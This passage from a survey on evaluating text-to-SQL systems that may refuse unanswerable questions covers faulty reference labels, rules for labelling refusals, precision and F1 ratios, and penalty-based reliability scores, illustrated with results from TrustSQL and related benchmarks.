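Every automatic method above relies on the reference query, so a mistake in that query can cause right answers to be scored as wrong. One question in Liu and colleagues' set asks for the mobile number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for "timmothy" and "ward" in lower case, but the database capitalizes the names and its text comparisons are case-sensitive, so the query returns nothing. A system that finds the number gets a W, and one that returns an empty table gets an A. Another question asks which car model saves the most gasoline. The database stores miles per gallon as text, so the reference query sorts the values alphabetically and returns a Citroën instead of a Mazda. Based on the experts' audit, Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the 508 questions have a defective reference query, with a 95% confidence interval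 of 12% to 23%.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found even more problems in two harder benchmarks. An AI agent checked each question and its reference query, and human SQL experts reviewed every problem it reported. They then looked for similar errors elsewhere in the data. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow. These figures include ambiguous questions. They count defective examples rather than wrong labels, and a system can still get the right label on a defective example.

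The most common problem, present in 58% of the defective examples in each benchmark, was a misunderstanding of the data or the schema. Some reference queries looked up who had edited a post when the question asked who had written it. Other errors came from misunderstanding the subject, such as one query that treated "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, although the K stands for kindergarten. In seven Spider 2.0-Snow examples, a system could pass only by removing quotation marks from its output, a requirement that wasn't in the question.

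Jin and colleagues then took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that had errors and ran 16 systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% accuracy and from seventh place to a tie for first. Two other systems each fell nine places. On average, 16.4 of a system's 100 answers changed from wrong to correct and 8.0 from correct to wrong. Some answers changed because the corrected questions were clearer, so not every change reflects a faulty label. Still, the original scores were a poor guide to which system was best.

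### How a penalty magnifies labelling errors

Labelling a correct query as wrong lowers an ordinary accuracy score by one point. If wrong queries carry a penalty of c points, the same mistake lowers the score by 1 + c points, because the system loses the point for a correct query and also receives the penalty. Labelling a wrong query as correct raises the score by 1 + c points.

Suppose a system is given 1,000 answerable questions. It answers 660 correctly and 40 incorrectly, and refuses 300. If a correct query scores +1, a refusal 0 and a wrong query −10, its score is (660 − 10 × 40) / 1,000 = 26%. The table shows what happens if the evaluator mislabels 20 queries.

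| Labels | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Score with a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels right | 660 | 40 | 66% | 26% |
| 20 correct queries labelled wrong | 640 | 60 | 64% | 4% |
| 20 wrong queries labelled correct | 680 | 20 | 68% | 48% |

The 20 mistakes affect less than 3% of the system's 700 queries, but they move the score by 22 points in either direction. If four more correct queries were labelled wrong, the score would be negative. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the change in score depends on how many more there are in one direction than the other. For the average system in the test by Jin and colleagues, the corrections turned 8.4 more answers per hundred from wrong to correct than from correct to wrong. Accuracy rose by 8.4 points, but a score with a penalty of 10 would have risen by 92.

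Reviewing only the queries labelled wrong can only raise the score, because it cannot find errors among the queries labelled correct. Evaluators may still choose this review because fewer queries are labelled wrong and each one lowers the score heavily. When Liu and colleagues relabelled only the answers that the test suite had rejected, Kwai-AutoSQL's risk appeared to be 4.8%. The experts, who judged both accepted and rejected answers, put it at 17.2%. Song and colleagues' judge has the same limitation, since it reviewed only the answers that had failed exact match.

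It is better to check all the queries labelled wrong and a random sample of those labelled correct. In the example above, if 15% of the 660 queries labelled correct were actually wrong, as the experts found for Kwai-AutoSQL, the score would fall from 26% to −83%. The share would probably be lower in a system that refuses well, because the experts' figure includes answers that such a system would have withheld.

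### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a response that gives the user no query and no answer. The clearest form is a fixed output reserved for refusals. The 2024 shared task on hospital records required null for unanswerable questions, as *PromptMind Team at EHRSQL-2024* (2024) describes, and one of the prompts in TrustSQL used the label "not_answerable". Lee and colleagues also wanted systems in the shared task to refuse when they would probably answer wrongly. A null doesn't show which reason applied, but the evaluator can label it M or R without knowing the reason.

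Other responses need a rule. The following one is based on what the user receives.

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Null or an explicit refusal | M | R |
| Query that fails to run | W | U |
| Query with an empty result | A if the right result is empty, otherwise W | U |
| Clarifying question, in a test with one turn | M, reported separately | R, reported separately |
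| Answer from general knowledge, without a query | W | U |

**Failed queries.** If someone asks about attendance capacity and the system writes `SELECT avg(attendance_capacity) FROM show`, the database reports that the column doesn't exist. Counting this as a correct refusal would reward the system for inventing a column. But if the complete product catches the error and tells the user that it cannot answer, the evaluator should count that as a refusal. The evaluator has to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole product. Evaluators should also count failed queries separately, because an error message harms users less than a false number.

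An empty table counts as an answer, because it means that nothing matches. That is correct if the user asks for Dutch cities larger than Amsterdam, but misleading if the database doesn't record what the user asked about. For example, if a promoter asks which shows were cancelled and the database doesn't record cancellations, an empty table suggests that none were.

A clarifying question gives the user neither a query nor an answer, so it counts as a refusal if the test ends there. The results should list it separately, because the conversation would normally continue and ABISS showed that models often go on to write an unsupported query. In a test with several turns, the evaluator should label the final response instead.

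An agent may run several queries to explore the database before it replies, and these don't count as answers. In Song and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o took an average of 2.1 steps before correctly refusing a question. Only the response that reaches the user is scored, so an answer that a separate filter withholds counts as a refusal.

**Answers from general knowledge** are easy to mislabel as refusals, because a program that looks only for SQL will find none. Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues (2025) show how common these answers can be in *M3*, which presents a system that lets a language model query the hospital database MIMIC-IV. They tested the system with the open model gpt-oss-20B on 100 unanswerable questions from the 2024 shared task, and a panel with both database and clinical expertise reviewed the responses.

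| Response to an unanswerable question | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct refusal | 69 |
| SQL that used data unrelated to the request | 12 |
| Answer from general knowledge | 15 |
| Other, such as a clarifying question or a misinterpretation | 4 |

In the 12 cases with SQL, the model ran a valid query but gave the result a misleading name. For example, when asked for certain patients' invoice numbers, it returned event identifiers labelled as invoice numbers. The 15 general-knowledge answers included a summary of the side effects of the drug propofol and treatment advice for atrial fibrillation. Such information may be true, but it doesn't come from the hospital's records, and a user could think it does. Al Attrach and colleagues counted these answers as failures.

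A program that treated every response without SQL as a refusal would have raised the refusal rate from 69% to at least 84%. The effect on a score with penalties is much larger. With +1 for a refusal and −10 for any other response, the panel's labels give (69 − 10 × 31) / 100 = −241%. Counting the 15 general-knowledge answers as refusals gives (84 − 10 × 16) / 100 = −76%, although the system's responses are the same.

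## Ratios: query precision, coverage and the quality of refusals

Once every output has a label, the evaluator can compute ratios from the five counts (A, M, W, U and R). Each ratio omits or combines some outcomes, and a crude policy such as refusing everything can often score perfectly on one of them. The choice of ratio therefore matters when comparing systems. Two systems from TrustSQL have almost the same query precision, but one gives its users nearly five times as many correct answers as the other.

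### Two systems on the same hospital questions

Both systems faced TrustSQL's 1,868 test questions on hospital records, of which 934 are answerable and 934 unanswerable.

The cautious pipeline has three steps. GPT-4o screens each question and refuses those that look unanswerable. GPT-3.5 writes SQL for the rest, with similar examples in its prompt. GPT-4o then checks whether each query is correct, and the pipeline withholds those that fail.

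The other system is a single, much smaller model, T5-3B, which the researchers trained on 4,674 hospital questions. As T5 writes a query, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word). The system uses the lowest of these probabilities as its confidence score, a method called MAXPROB, and refuses when the score falls below a threshold.

| System | A | M | W | U | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
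| Cautious pipeline | 150 | 776 | 8 | 12 | 922 |
| T5 with a threshold | 725 | 183 | 26 | 65 | 869 |

Lee and colleagues' tables in TrustSQL give the number of queries written and the number correct for each group of questions. The other counts here come from subtraction. For instance, the pipeline wrote 158 queries for answerable questions and got 150 right, so W is 8 and M is 934 − 158 = 776. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the counts are weak evidence of what current systems can do, but the same arithmetic applies to any system.

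### Five basic ratios

| Ratio | Formula | Pipeline | T5 | Not in the formula | Crude policy that does best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query precision | A/(A+W+U) | 88.2% | 88.8% | M, R | Answer one very easy question, refuse the rest |
| Coverage | (A+W+U)/all questions | 9.1% | 43.7% | Whether a query or refusal is right | Answer everything |
| Correct share of answerable questions | A/(A+M+W) | 16.1% | 77.6% | U, R | Answer everything |
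| Refusal precision | R/(R+M) | 54.3% | 82.6% | A, W, U | Refuse one obviously unanswerable question, answer the rest |
| Refusal recall | R/(R+U) | 98.7% | 93.0% | A, M, W | Refuse everything |

**Query precision** is the ratio closest to what a user wants to know about an answer, which is how likely it is to be right. Some papers report its complement, the share of answers that are wrong, which Richardson (2026) calls the selective risk in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*. The two systems differ by 0.6 points in precision, although the pipeline refused 776 answerable questions and T5 refused 183. The formula doesn't count missed answers, so a system can refuse any number of answerable questions without lowering its precision. If it refuses every question, its precision is 0/0, and the evaluator should report it as undefined rather than as 0% or 100%.

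Query precision also depends on the mix of questions in the test. If both systems kept their rates of correct, wrong and refused responses for answerable and unanswerable questions, but nine out of ten questions were answerable instead of half, precision would rise to 94.1% for the pipeline and 95.6% for T5. With only one answerable question in ten, it would fall to 56.4% and 54.3%, and the pipeline would have the higher precision. Reports of precision should therefore include the share of unanswerable questions. An evaluator who knows roughly how often real users ask unanswerable questions can reweight the two groups to estimate the precision those users would see.

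**Coverage** is the share of questions for which the system writes a query. If every test question is answerable, higher coverage is better as long as precision does not fall. This is no longer true when the test also includes unanswerable questions. A perfect system would have a coverage of exactly 50% on the hospital questions, and anything higher would include queries for unanswerable questions. Reporting coverage separately for the two groups is clearer. The pipeline wrote a query for 16.9% of the answerable questions and 1.3% of the unanswerable ones, while T5 did so for 80.4% and 7.0%.

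Coverage and precision together show how many correct and incorrect answers a refusal rule removes. Song and colleagues added a monitor to a GPT-4o agent that answers hospital questions. The monitor can refuse a question at the start, stop the agent partway or withhold its answer at the end. With the mildest penalty for mistakes, coverage fell from 84% to 55%, and precision, the accuracy of the delivered answers, rose from 54% to 69%. Multiplying the two figures shows that correct answers per hundred questions fell from about 45 to 38 and incorrect ones from about 39 to 17. The monitor thus removed roughly three incorrect answers for each correct one.

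**The share of answerable questions answered correctly** is the traditional accuracy measure. The two systems differ most here, with the pipeline at 16% and T5 at 78%.

### What the refused questions would have produced

Refusal recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the system refuses. It is the only refusal measure available to studies that test only unanswerable questions, such as the one that found 69 correct refusals out of 100. The pipeline has the higher recall, but a system that refuses every question would have 100% recall.

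Refusal precision is the share of refused questions that are unanswerable. It helps detect indiscriminate refusing, because a system that refuses everything scores only the share of all questions that are unanswerable, here 50%. The pipeline scores 54.3%, barely above that.

Refusal precision is also flawed, because it counts every refusal of an answerable question as a mistake, even if the system would have answered wrongly. We can work out how often that happened in TrustSQL, because Lee and colleagues also ran both SQL writers on the answerable questions with no option to refuse. GPT-3.5 then got 769 of the 934 right, and T5 got 811. Comparing these figures with the counts above shows whether the refusals replaced correct or wrong answers.

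| System | Refusals | Would have been correct | Would have been wrong | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious pipeline | 1,698 | 619 | 157 | 922 |
| T5 with a threshold | 1,052 | 86 | 97 | 869 |

More than half of T5's 183 missed answers would have been wrong queries. Counting those refusals as justified raises T5's share of justified refusals from 82.6%, its refusal precision, to 92%. The pipeline's share rises from 54.3% to 64%. An evaluator can do the same calculation for any system that keeps the queries it withholds or can run with its refusals switched off. The calculation separates missed answers that need a better refusal rule, because the withheld query was correct, from those that need a better SQL writer, because it was wrong.

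### Combining ratios with F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of a precision and a recall, or twice their product divided by their sum. It is high only if both are high, so some of the crude policies above score poorly on it. Four versions are relevant here.

| Version | Formula | Pipeline | T5 | T5 answering everything | Refusing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition F1 | 2(A+W)/(2A+2W+M+U) | 28.6% | 85.8% | 66.7% | 0% |
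| Answer F1 | 2A/(2A+2W+M+U) | 27.2% | 82.9% | 57.9% | 0% |
| Refusal F1 | 2R/(2R+M+U) | 70.1% | 87.5% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Combined F1 | Harmonic mean of answer F1 and refusal F1 | 39.2% | 85.1% | 0% | 0% |

Recognition F1 and answer F1 come from EHRSQL, where Lee and colleagues call them F1ans and F1exe. Recognition F1 measures only whether the system attempts the right questions, so a wrong query for an answerable question counts as a success. Answer F1 requires the query to be correct. It combines query precision with the share of answerable questions that the system answers correctly.

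Neither formula contains R. A correct refusal helps only indirectly, by avoiding an unsupported query, and a system that never refuses can still score well. The baseline T5 model in EHRSQL had a recognition F1 of 80.3% and an answer F1 of 76.6% without refusing anything, although its query precision was only 64.0%. When it refused its least certain queries, precision rose to 88.8%, and the share of answerable questions it answered correctly fell only from 95.4% to 91.1%.

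One advantage of leaving out R is that adding a thousand absurd questions that every system refuses would not change answer F1, though it would raise refusal recall and refusal F1. Sullutrone and colleagues use a related ratio in ABISS. For a test without ambiguous questions, their execution accuracy is A/(A+M+W+U), which also leaves out only the correct refusals. On this measure, the pipeline scores 15.9% and T5 scores 72.6%.

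Refusal F1 combines refusal precision and refusal recall. Papers that present a detector for unanswerable questions often lead with a score of this kind. *LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's internal activations to decide whether to refuse before the model writes any SQL, and reports an average F1 across four datasets of 88.5% with one model and 88.8% with another. Refusal F1 is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show how many of the queries the system goes on to write are correct, because the formula doesn't include A or W. The score also needs a baseline, because refusing every question gives 66.7% when half of them are unanswerable.

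An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, proposed the combined F1 for general question answering. Always answering and always refusing both score zero on it, since the first produces no correct refusals and the second no correct answers. They also use the name F1ans, but for what the table calls answer F1, so readers can't tell from the label alone which formula a paper used.

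An and Xu's version also groups questions by whether the model answered them correctly before it learned to refuse, rather than by whether they are answerable. Refusing a question that the model would have got wrong then counts as a correct refusal. With this grouping, the combined F1 rises from 39.2% to 45.2% for the pipeline and from 85.1% to 90.3% for T5. An and Xu acknowledge that their grouping requires knowing what the model could do before it learned to refuse. Grouping by answerability is more practical for comparing unrelated systems because it gives every system the same questions to refuse.

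Combining ratios carelessly can reward mistakes. An and Xu examine an earlier measure that averages accuracy and truthfulness, with weights that depend on how often the system answers. It is also called the reliability score, but its formula differs from TrustSQL's. On a test with only unanswerable questions, a system that refuses all of them scores 0, while one that invents answers to half of them scores 0.25.

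The combined F1 avoids that fault but, like answer F1, it gives M and U the same weight. Refusing to look up a drug dose that the database contains therefore counts against a system as much as inventing one that it doesn't. In answer F1, a wrong query has twice the weight of either error. These weights follow from the definition of the harmonic mean, so changing them requires a score with an explicit penalty.

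### Why caution doesn't guarantee precision

Lee and colleagues found in TrustSQL that a system that answers less often is not always right more often when it does answer. Three of their systems show how far the expected pattern can fail on the Spider databases, in a test with 527 answerable and 527 unanswerable questions.

| System | A | M | W | U | R | Query precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
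| GPT-3.5, five votes | 25 | 498 | 4 | 18 | 509 | 25/47 = 53.2% |
| Question filter, then DIN-SQL | 294 | 143 | 90 | 31 | 496 | 294/415 = 70.8% |
| T5, distance from training data | 1 | 526 | 0 | 0 | 527 | 1/1 = 100% |

The five-vote system answers only if its five sampled queries agree. DIN-SQL splits the writing of a query into smaller steps. Here it used GPT-3.5, after GPT-4o had screened the question. It wrote almost nine times as many queries as the five-vote system, and a larger share of them were correct. The T5 variant refuses any question whose internal representation lies too far from those in the training data. Its threshold was so strict that it answered only one question. That answer was correct, so the system's precision is 100%, but based on a single query.

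A refusal rule raises precision only if the queries it withholds are correct less often than queries overall. If 70% of all queries are correct and the rule withholds 100 queries, 70 of them correct, precision stays at 70% and users lose 70 correct answers.

The last step of the hospital pipeline came close to this. After the question filter, GPT-3.5 had written 764 correct queries, 145 wrong ones and 104 unsupported ones, a precision of 75.4%. GPT-4o's check then withheld 843 of these 1,013 queries. Of those withheld, 614 (73%) were correct, nearly the same share as in the whole set. Of the 170 queries it kept, 150 were correct, compared with about 128 if the 170 had been chosen at random. The check therefore raised precision to 88.2% by selecting slightly better than chance, but it withheld most of the correct queries.

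The five-vote system on Spider had a different weakness, in that its vote hardly separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It answered 5.5% of the answerable questions and 3.4% of the unanswerable ones, for which it wrote 18 queries. A model that misreads "attendance capacity" as "attendance" may well repeat the mistake in all five votes, and the query then passes. On answerable questions the agreement rule worked fairly well. GPT-3.5 alone was correct on 54.5% of them, while 25 of the 29 queries that survived the vote were correct, or 86%, compared with 77% for DIN-SQL.

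On the hospital questions, the same voting method had the highest precision of all the systems in TrustSQL, at 89.7%. It answered 52% of the answerable questions and only 3% of the unanswerable ones. One likely reason is that the prompt for the hospital data included similar questions with their SQL, while the prompt for Spider used fixed examples from other databases. The votes on the hospital data therefore probably agreed mostly when the question was familiar. A refusal rule that works on one database may do poorly on another, so its precision has to be measured again.

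Agreement can be a weak signal even when every question has an answer. Richardson had GPT-4o-mini write eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions, took the most frequent one and used the number of identical copies as the confidence score. The AUROC for telling correct queries from incorrect ones was 0.675, and on 490 Spider questions it was 0.618, not far above the 0.5 of random scoring. With a target error rate of 20% among answered questions, the system could answer 1% of the questions using agreement, 9% using GPT-4o as a judge of the finished query, and 21% using a classifier trained on the same databases. GPT-4o-mini is a weak model by current standards, and 45% of its most frequent queries were correct, so these shares would be higher for a better SQL writer.

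Newer models show a similar pattern when the caution comes from the prompt. Lin and colleagues report how often the 16 models in PremiseSQL were correct when they wrote SQL for a sound question. The table also gives query precision over sound and flawed questions combined, estimated from their averages by counting a partial refusal as half a query.

| Prompt | Sound questions answered correctly | Correct among queries for sound questions | Estimated query precision, all questions |
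|---|---|---|---|
| Only asks for SQL | 71.3% | 72.2% | 39% |
| Warns of possible errors | 65.2% | 72.2% | 51% |
| Asserts that there is a flaw | 39.9% | 76.2% | 68% |

Under the strongest prompt, queries for sound questions were only four percentage points more likely to be correct, so the extra refusals did little to filter out bad SQL. Nearly all of the improvement in the last column comes from refusing flawed questions, which make up half of this test. In a workplace where most questions are sound, the same prompt would improve precision little, and users would still lose over 40% of their correct answers.

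### Which ratios to report together

No single ratio distinguishes all five outcomes, but three are enough if the evaluator also states how many questions of each kind the test contains:

- query precision, A/(A+W+U)
- the correct share of answerable questions, A/(A+M+W)
- refusal recall, R/(R+U)

A reader can recover every count from these ratios. For T5, 77.6% of 934 answerable questions gives A = 725. A refusal recall of 93.0% on 934 unanswerable questions gives R = 869 and U = 65. A precision of 88.8% means the 725 correct queries were among about 816 queries in total, so W = 816 − 725 − 65 = 26, and T5 refused the other 183 answerable questions.

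Each of the three ratios gives information that the other two don't. *Query Carefully* reports accuracy on answerable questions and detection of unanswerable ones as separate scores, so a good result on one group can't mask a bad result on the other. But without query precision, a system that answers 70% of the answerable questions correctly and refuses the rest would look the same as one that answers 70% correctly and gets the rest wrong. Precision without the correct share of answerable questions would make the pipeline and T5 look equal. Without refusal recall, W and U would be mixed together, so a developer wouldn't know whether to improve the SQL or the detection of unanswerable questions.

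Publishing the five counts is better still, since it takes one line, avoids rounding and lets others compute any ratio they prefer, including coverage and refusal precision. It also shows which results rest on so few queries that chance could change the percentage a lot, such as the 100% from one query or the 53.2% from 47. F1 can serve as a summary for ranking many systems, provided the report gives the formula and the scores of the two crude policies on the same test.

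## Combining the outcomes in one score with a penalty

The formula for F1 fixes how much each kind of mistake counts. An evaluator who thinks that a false lab value does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good can't build that judgement into it. The reliability score, which Lee and colleagues introduced in TrustSQL, lets the evaluator choose the weight. Each question earns points according to its outcome:

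| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct query (A) | +1 |
| Correct refusal (R) | +1 |
| Missed answer (M) | 0 |
| Wrong query (W) | −c |
| Unsupported query (U) | −c |

The score is the mean over all N questions, usually given in percent:

RS(c) = (A + R − c(W + U)) / N

The penalty, c, is the number of correct outcomes that one wrong or unsupported query cancels. In the ten-question test from the start, the bold system gave six correct answers and four false ones. The cautious system gave five correct answers and refused the other five questions, two of which were unanswerable. The cautious system scores 70% at any penalty, while the bold system scores 60% with no penalty, 20% with a penalty of 1 and −340% with a penalty of 10. The bold system was 12.5 points ahead in accuracy on answerable questions.

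The formula can also be written as

RS(c) = RS(0) − c × (W + U)/N

RS(0) is the share of questions the system handled correctly, and (W + U)/N is the share on which it gave a false answer. A system's score therefore falls in a straight line as the penalty rises, and more steeply if the system makes more errors.

### From questions about images to questions about databases

The score is based on a measure for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) had in mind users with impaired sight, who usually can't check an answer against the image. The best models they tested answered more than 70% of questions correctly. But when they used a model's own probabilities to choose which questions it should refuse, it could answer fewer than 7.5% of all questions while keeping errors to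 1% of its answers.

Their measure, effective reliability, gives an answer between 0 and 1 point according to how many human annotators gave the same answer. An answer that matches none of theirs loses c points, and a refusal scores 0. Whitehead and colleagues reported results for penalties of 1, 10 and 100.

In an earlier measure for classifiers, the suggested value for refusals was negative. Whitehead and colleagues chose zero because it gives the score a clear upper limit. A model that refuses exactly the questions it would get wrong gets a score equal to its ordinary accuracy, whatever the penalty.

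The same reasoning gives a ceiling for text-to-SQL. On TrustSQL's hospital questions, T5 wrote correct queries for 811 of the 934 answerable questions when it had no option to refuse. If it refused exactly the questions it would otherwise get wrong, it would score (811 + 934)/1,868, or 93.4%, at every penalty. If it never refused, it would score −522% at a penalty of 10. With its confidence threshold, T5 scored 36.6%. Most of the gap between that score and 100% therefore comes from the refusal rule, and only a little from T5's errors in writing SQL.

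Unlike effective reliability, TrustSQL gives no partial credit, because a query either returns the right result or doesn't. It also gives a point for refusing an unanswerable question, whereas effective reliability scores all refusals the same. Some newer work keeps the older rule for refusals. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that answer from retrieved documents, gives 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for any refusal.

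### The reasons for each value

Lee and colleagues define c as the harm done by a wrong or unsupported query divided by the benefit of a correct query or refusal. W and U carry the same penalty because the user receives a false result in both cases.

Because a correct refusal earns a point, an unsupported query loses c + 1 points compared with refusing, while a wrong query loses only c. The difference hardly matters at a penalty of 10. At a penalty of 0, however, a system loses nothing by guessing at an answerable question but still loses a point by guessing at an unanswerable one.

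A missed answer scores zero because it neither helps nor misleads the user, but the system gives up the point it could have earned with a correct query. At a penalty of 10, refusing ten questions it would have answered correctly lowers a system's score as much as answering one question wrongly when it should have refused.

### Scoring the two hospital systems

The table applies the formula to the cautious pipeline and to T5 with a threshold. The last column uses a penalty equal to the number of test questions, 1,868, which Lee and colleagues included as the strictest setting.

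| System | A + R | W + U | RS(0) | RS(10) | RS(N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious pipeline | 1,072 | 20 | 57.4% | 46.7% | −1,943% |
| T5 with a threshold | 1,594 | 91 | 85.3% | 36.6% | −9,015% |

At a penalty of 10, the pipeline scores (1,072 − 10 × 20)/1,868 = 46.7%. T5 leads the pipeline by 28 points without a penalty but trails it by 10 points at this penalty. Both systems then score below the 50% that refusing every question would earn on this test.

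The pipeline's higher overall score comes from the unanswerable questions. At a penalty of 10, the pipeline scores 85.9% on these questions and T5 scores 23.4%, because the pipeline wrote 12 unsupported queries and T5 wrote 65. On the answerable questions, T5 scores 49.8% and the pipeline only 7.5%. T5 would still be the better choice for a hospital whose staff rarely ask unanswerable questions.

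RS(N) is little more than a count of errors. With c = N, the score is the share of correct outcomes minus the number of errors, which for the pipeline is 0.574 − 20 = −19.43, or −1,943%. If the test were twice as long and the system made errors at the same rate, the score would be about twice as far below zero. TrustSQL's four test sets range from 952 to 1,868 questions, so a system's RS(N) scores aren't comparable across them.

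The pipeline's lead at a penalty of 10 also depends on scoring missed answers as zero, since it missed 776 and T5 missed 183. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models in general, deducts points for needless refusals and sets a separate wrong-answer penalty for each question. If each missed answer in the hospital test lost half a point, T5 would score 31.7% and the pipeline 25.9%. T5 overtakes the pipeline once the deduction reaches about a third of a point. An evaluator who believes that delay harms patients should therefore add such a deduction, or at least report M alongside the score.

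### How a less precise system can win

Two of the systems tested on Spider show that a penalty can favour the system whose answers are less often right.

| System | Query precision | A + R | W + U | RS(0) | RS(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, five votes | 53.2% | 534 | 22 | 50.7% | 29.8% |
| Question filter, then DIN-SQL | 70.8% | 790 | 121 | 75.0% | −39.8% |

The penalty depends on the total number of errors, whereas precision depends on the share of answers that are wrong. The voting system answers only 47 of the 1,054 questions, and nearly half of its answers are wrong. DIN-SQL answers 415 and gets a smaller share wrong, but that still amounts to 121 errors.

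Whether the reliability score or query precision matters more depends on the use. A hospital concerned with the total harm from false answers has reason to prefer the voting system, but any answer that system gives a doctor has only about an even chance of being correct. The voting system owes almost all of its score to 509 correct refusals, and it answered only 25 of the 527 answerable questions correctly. A good reliability score therefore doesn't mean that a user can rely on an individual answer, so evaluators should report query precision next to it.

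### The TrustSQL experiment

Lee and colleagues scored 14 systems on TrustSQL's four sets of questions. The models are old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they are still the broadest published comparison under this score.

Eight of the systems were pipelines, which combined a SQL writer with a filter for unanswerable questions, a check on the finished query, or both. The other six used a single model. Four were versions of T5 that refused when a confidence score was too low. The other two used GPT-3.5, one with examples of unanswerable questions in the prompt and the other with five votes that had to agree. The table shows the best system for each set of questions and each penalty.

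| Questions | Penalty 0 | Penalty 10 | Penalty N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Filter and GPT-3.5, 88.9% | Filter, GPT-3.5 and check, 51.4% | Filter, GPT-3.5 and check, −246% |
| Courses | Filter and GPT-3.5, 88.7% | Filter, GPT-3.5 and check, 45.8% | Filter, GPT-3.5 and check, −1,341% |
| Hospital records | Three systems tied, 85.3% | Filter, GPT-3.5 and check, 46.7% | Filter, GPT-3.5 and check, −1,943% |
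| Spider | Filter and DIN-SQL, 75.0% | T5, distance from training data, 50.1% | T5, distance from training data, 50.1% |

When errors carried no penalty, the best systems filtered the questions and answered all that remained. On three of the four sets, adding a penalty made the final check worthwhile. On the flight questions, the filter and GPT-3.5 produced 376 correct queries and 87 errors. Adding GPT-4o's check left 43 correct queries and 3 errors. The score without a penalty, RS(0), fell from 88.9% to 54.5%. The score with a penalty of 10, RS(10), rose from −2.5% to 51.4%, because removing 84 errors raised it far more than losing 333 correct queries lowered it.

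Systems can have the same RS(0) even if they make very different numbers of errors, as the three-way tie on the hospital records shows. Two versions of T5 and the combination of a filter and GPT-3.5 each handled 1,594 of the 1,868 questions correctly, but the T5 systems made 91 and 92 errors and the third system made 249. At a penalty of 10, the T5 systems scored about 36% and the third scored −48%.

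The T5 system that answered one question correctly and refused the other 1,053 scored highest on Spider under both penalties. GPT-3.5 with five votes came second on all four sets under both penalties, without a separate filter or check.

The experiment doesn't settle whether pipelines are better than single models, because the winning pipelines used GPT-4o to filter questions and check queries, while the single-model systems used only T5 or GPT-3.5. Among the systems built entirely from open models, a single T5 beat every pipeline on all four sets at a penalty of 10. Lee and colleagues also set each T5 threshold once, with a rule that gave correct and incorrect queries equal weight, and used it for every penalty. T5 might have scored higher under the stricter penalties if they had chosen thresholds for those penalties.

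At a penalty of 10, only 20 of the 56 scores were above zero. Several systems that scored reasonably well without a penalty did very badly with one. For instance, DIN-SQL with a filter scored 61.4% on the flight questions at a penalty of 0 and −304% at a penalty of 10.

### Scores for newer systems

In October 2026, Song and colleagues published reliability scores for five agents that answer questions about hospital records. They scored each agent alone and with the monitor that withholds doubtful answers. The underlying models are much older than the paper. Each cell gives the scores at penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

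| Agent | Alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% / −108% / −302% | 24% / 2% / 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2% / −134% / −353% | 21% / 8% / 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −23% / −161% / −391% | 6% / 3% / 3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −46% / −243% / −572% | 10% / 3% / 3% |
| Phi-4-mini | −46% / −203% / −464% | 4% / 3% / 3% |

The score falls linearly as the penalty rises, so scores at two penalties are enough to calculate the share of false answers. The score of GPT-4o alone drops 310 points between penalties of 1 and 9, so the model gave false answers to about 310/8, or 39%, of the questions. Qwen2.5-Coder and Phi-4-mini tie at a penalty of 1, although 22% of Qwen's answers were right and only 8.7% of Phi's. At a penalty of 9, Phi is 108 points ahead because it gave fewer false answers, as with the two Spider systems.

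Some recent papers use the score without a penalty. *FastOMOP* (Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of agents on three medical databases, using GPT-4.1 and the open model gpt-oss-120b, and reported RS(0) between 84% and 94%. All 2,047 questions had answers, so RS(0) equals accuracy. In a separate test, the system refused all 20 questions unrelated to the data. On the database with the lowest score, the system failed on 16% of the questions. RS(10) would be 84% if all these failures were refusals and −76% if they were all wrong queries.

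There appear to be no published reliability scores for models released in 2026. The nearest substitute is a rough estimate based on the averages that Lin and colleagues report for the 16 models in PremiseSQL. This estimate again treats a partial refusal as half a refusal and half a query.

| Prompt | Estimated RS(0) | Estimated RS(10) |
|---|---|---|
| Only asks for SQL | 45% | −504% |
| Warns of possible errors | 64% | −244% |
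| Asserts that there is a flaw | 67% | −28% |

These estimates are harsh on the models, because half of the questions are flawed and some of the flaws are ambiguities where a sensible guess may be acceptable. But under the first two prompts, better SQL alone would not bring the average above zero. Even if Claude Opus 5.5 had written a correct query every time it answered a sound question, it would score about −172% under the prompt that warns of errors, because it wrote queries for about half of the flawed questions. Under the third prompt, correct SQL would raise the average from −28% to about 41%, because the models refused nearly all of the flawed questions.

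### Averages that put no price on errors

Many benchmarks combine answers and refusals in a plain average, which gives one point for a correct response and none for anything else. This is the same as RS(0), apart from differences in how a benchmark weights its questions.

One example is Ent-SQL-Bench, a benchmark that Tian, Shen and colleagues (2026) built at the carmaker Li Auto and describe in *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL*. It has 1,262 questions of eight types. Four types call for SQL, and the other four call for a refusal or a clarifying question, for instance because the request is vague or mentions an undefined business metric. For those four, GPT-4o judges whether the system's reply agrees with a reference reply. The overall score is the mean of the accuracies on the eight types. The two middle columns of the table each show the average accuracy over four types.

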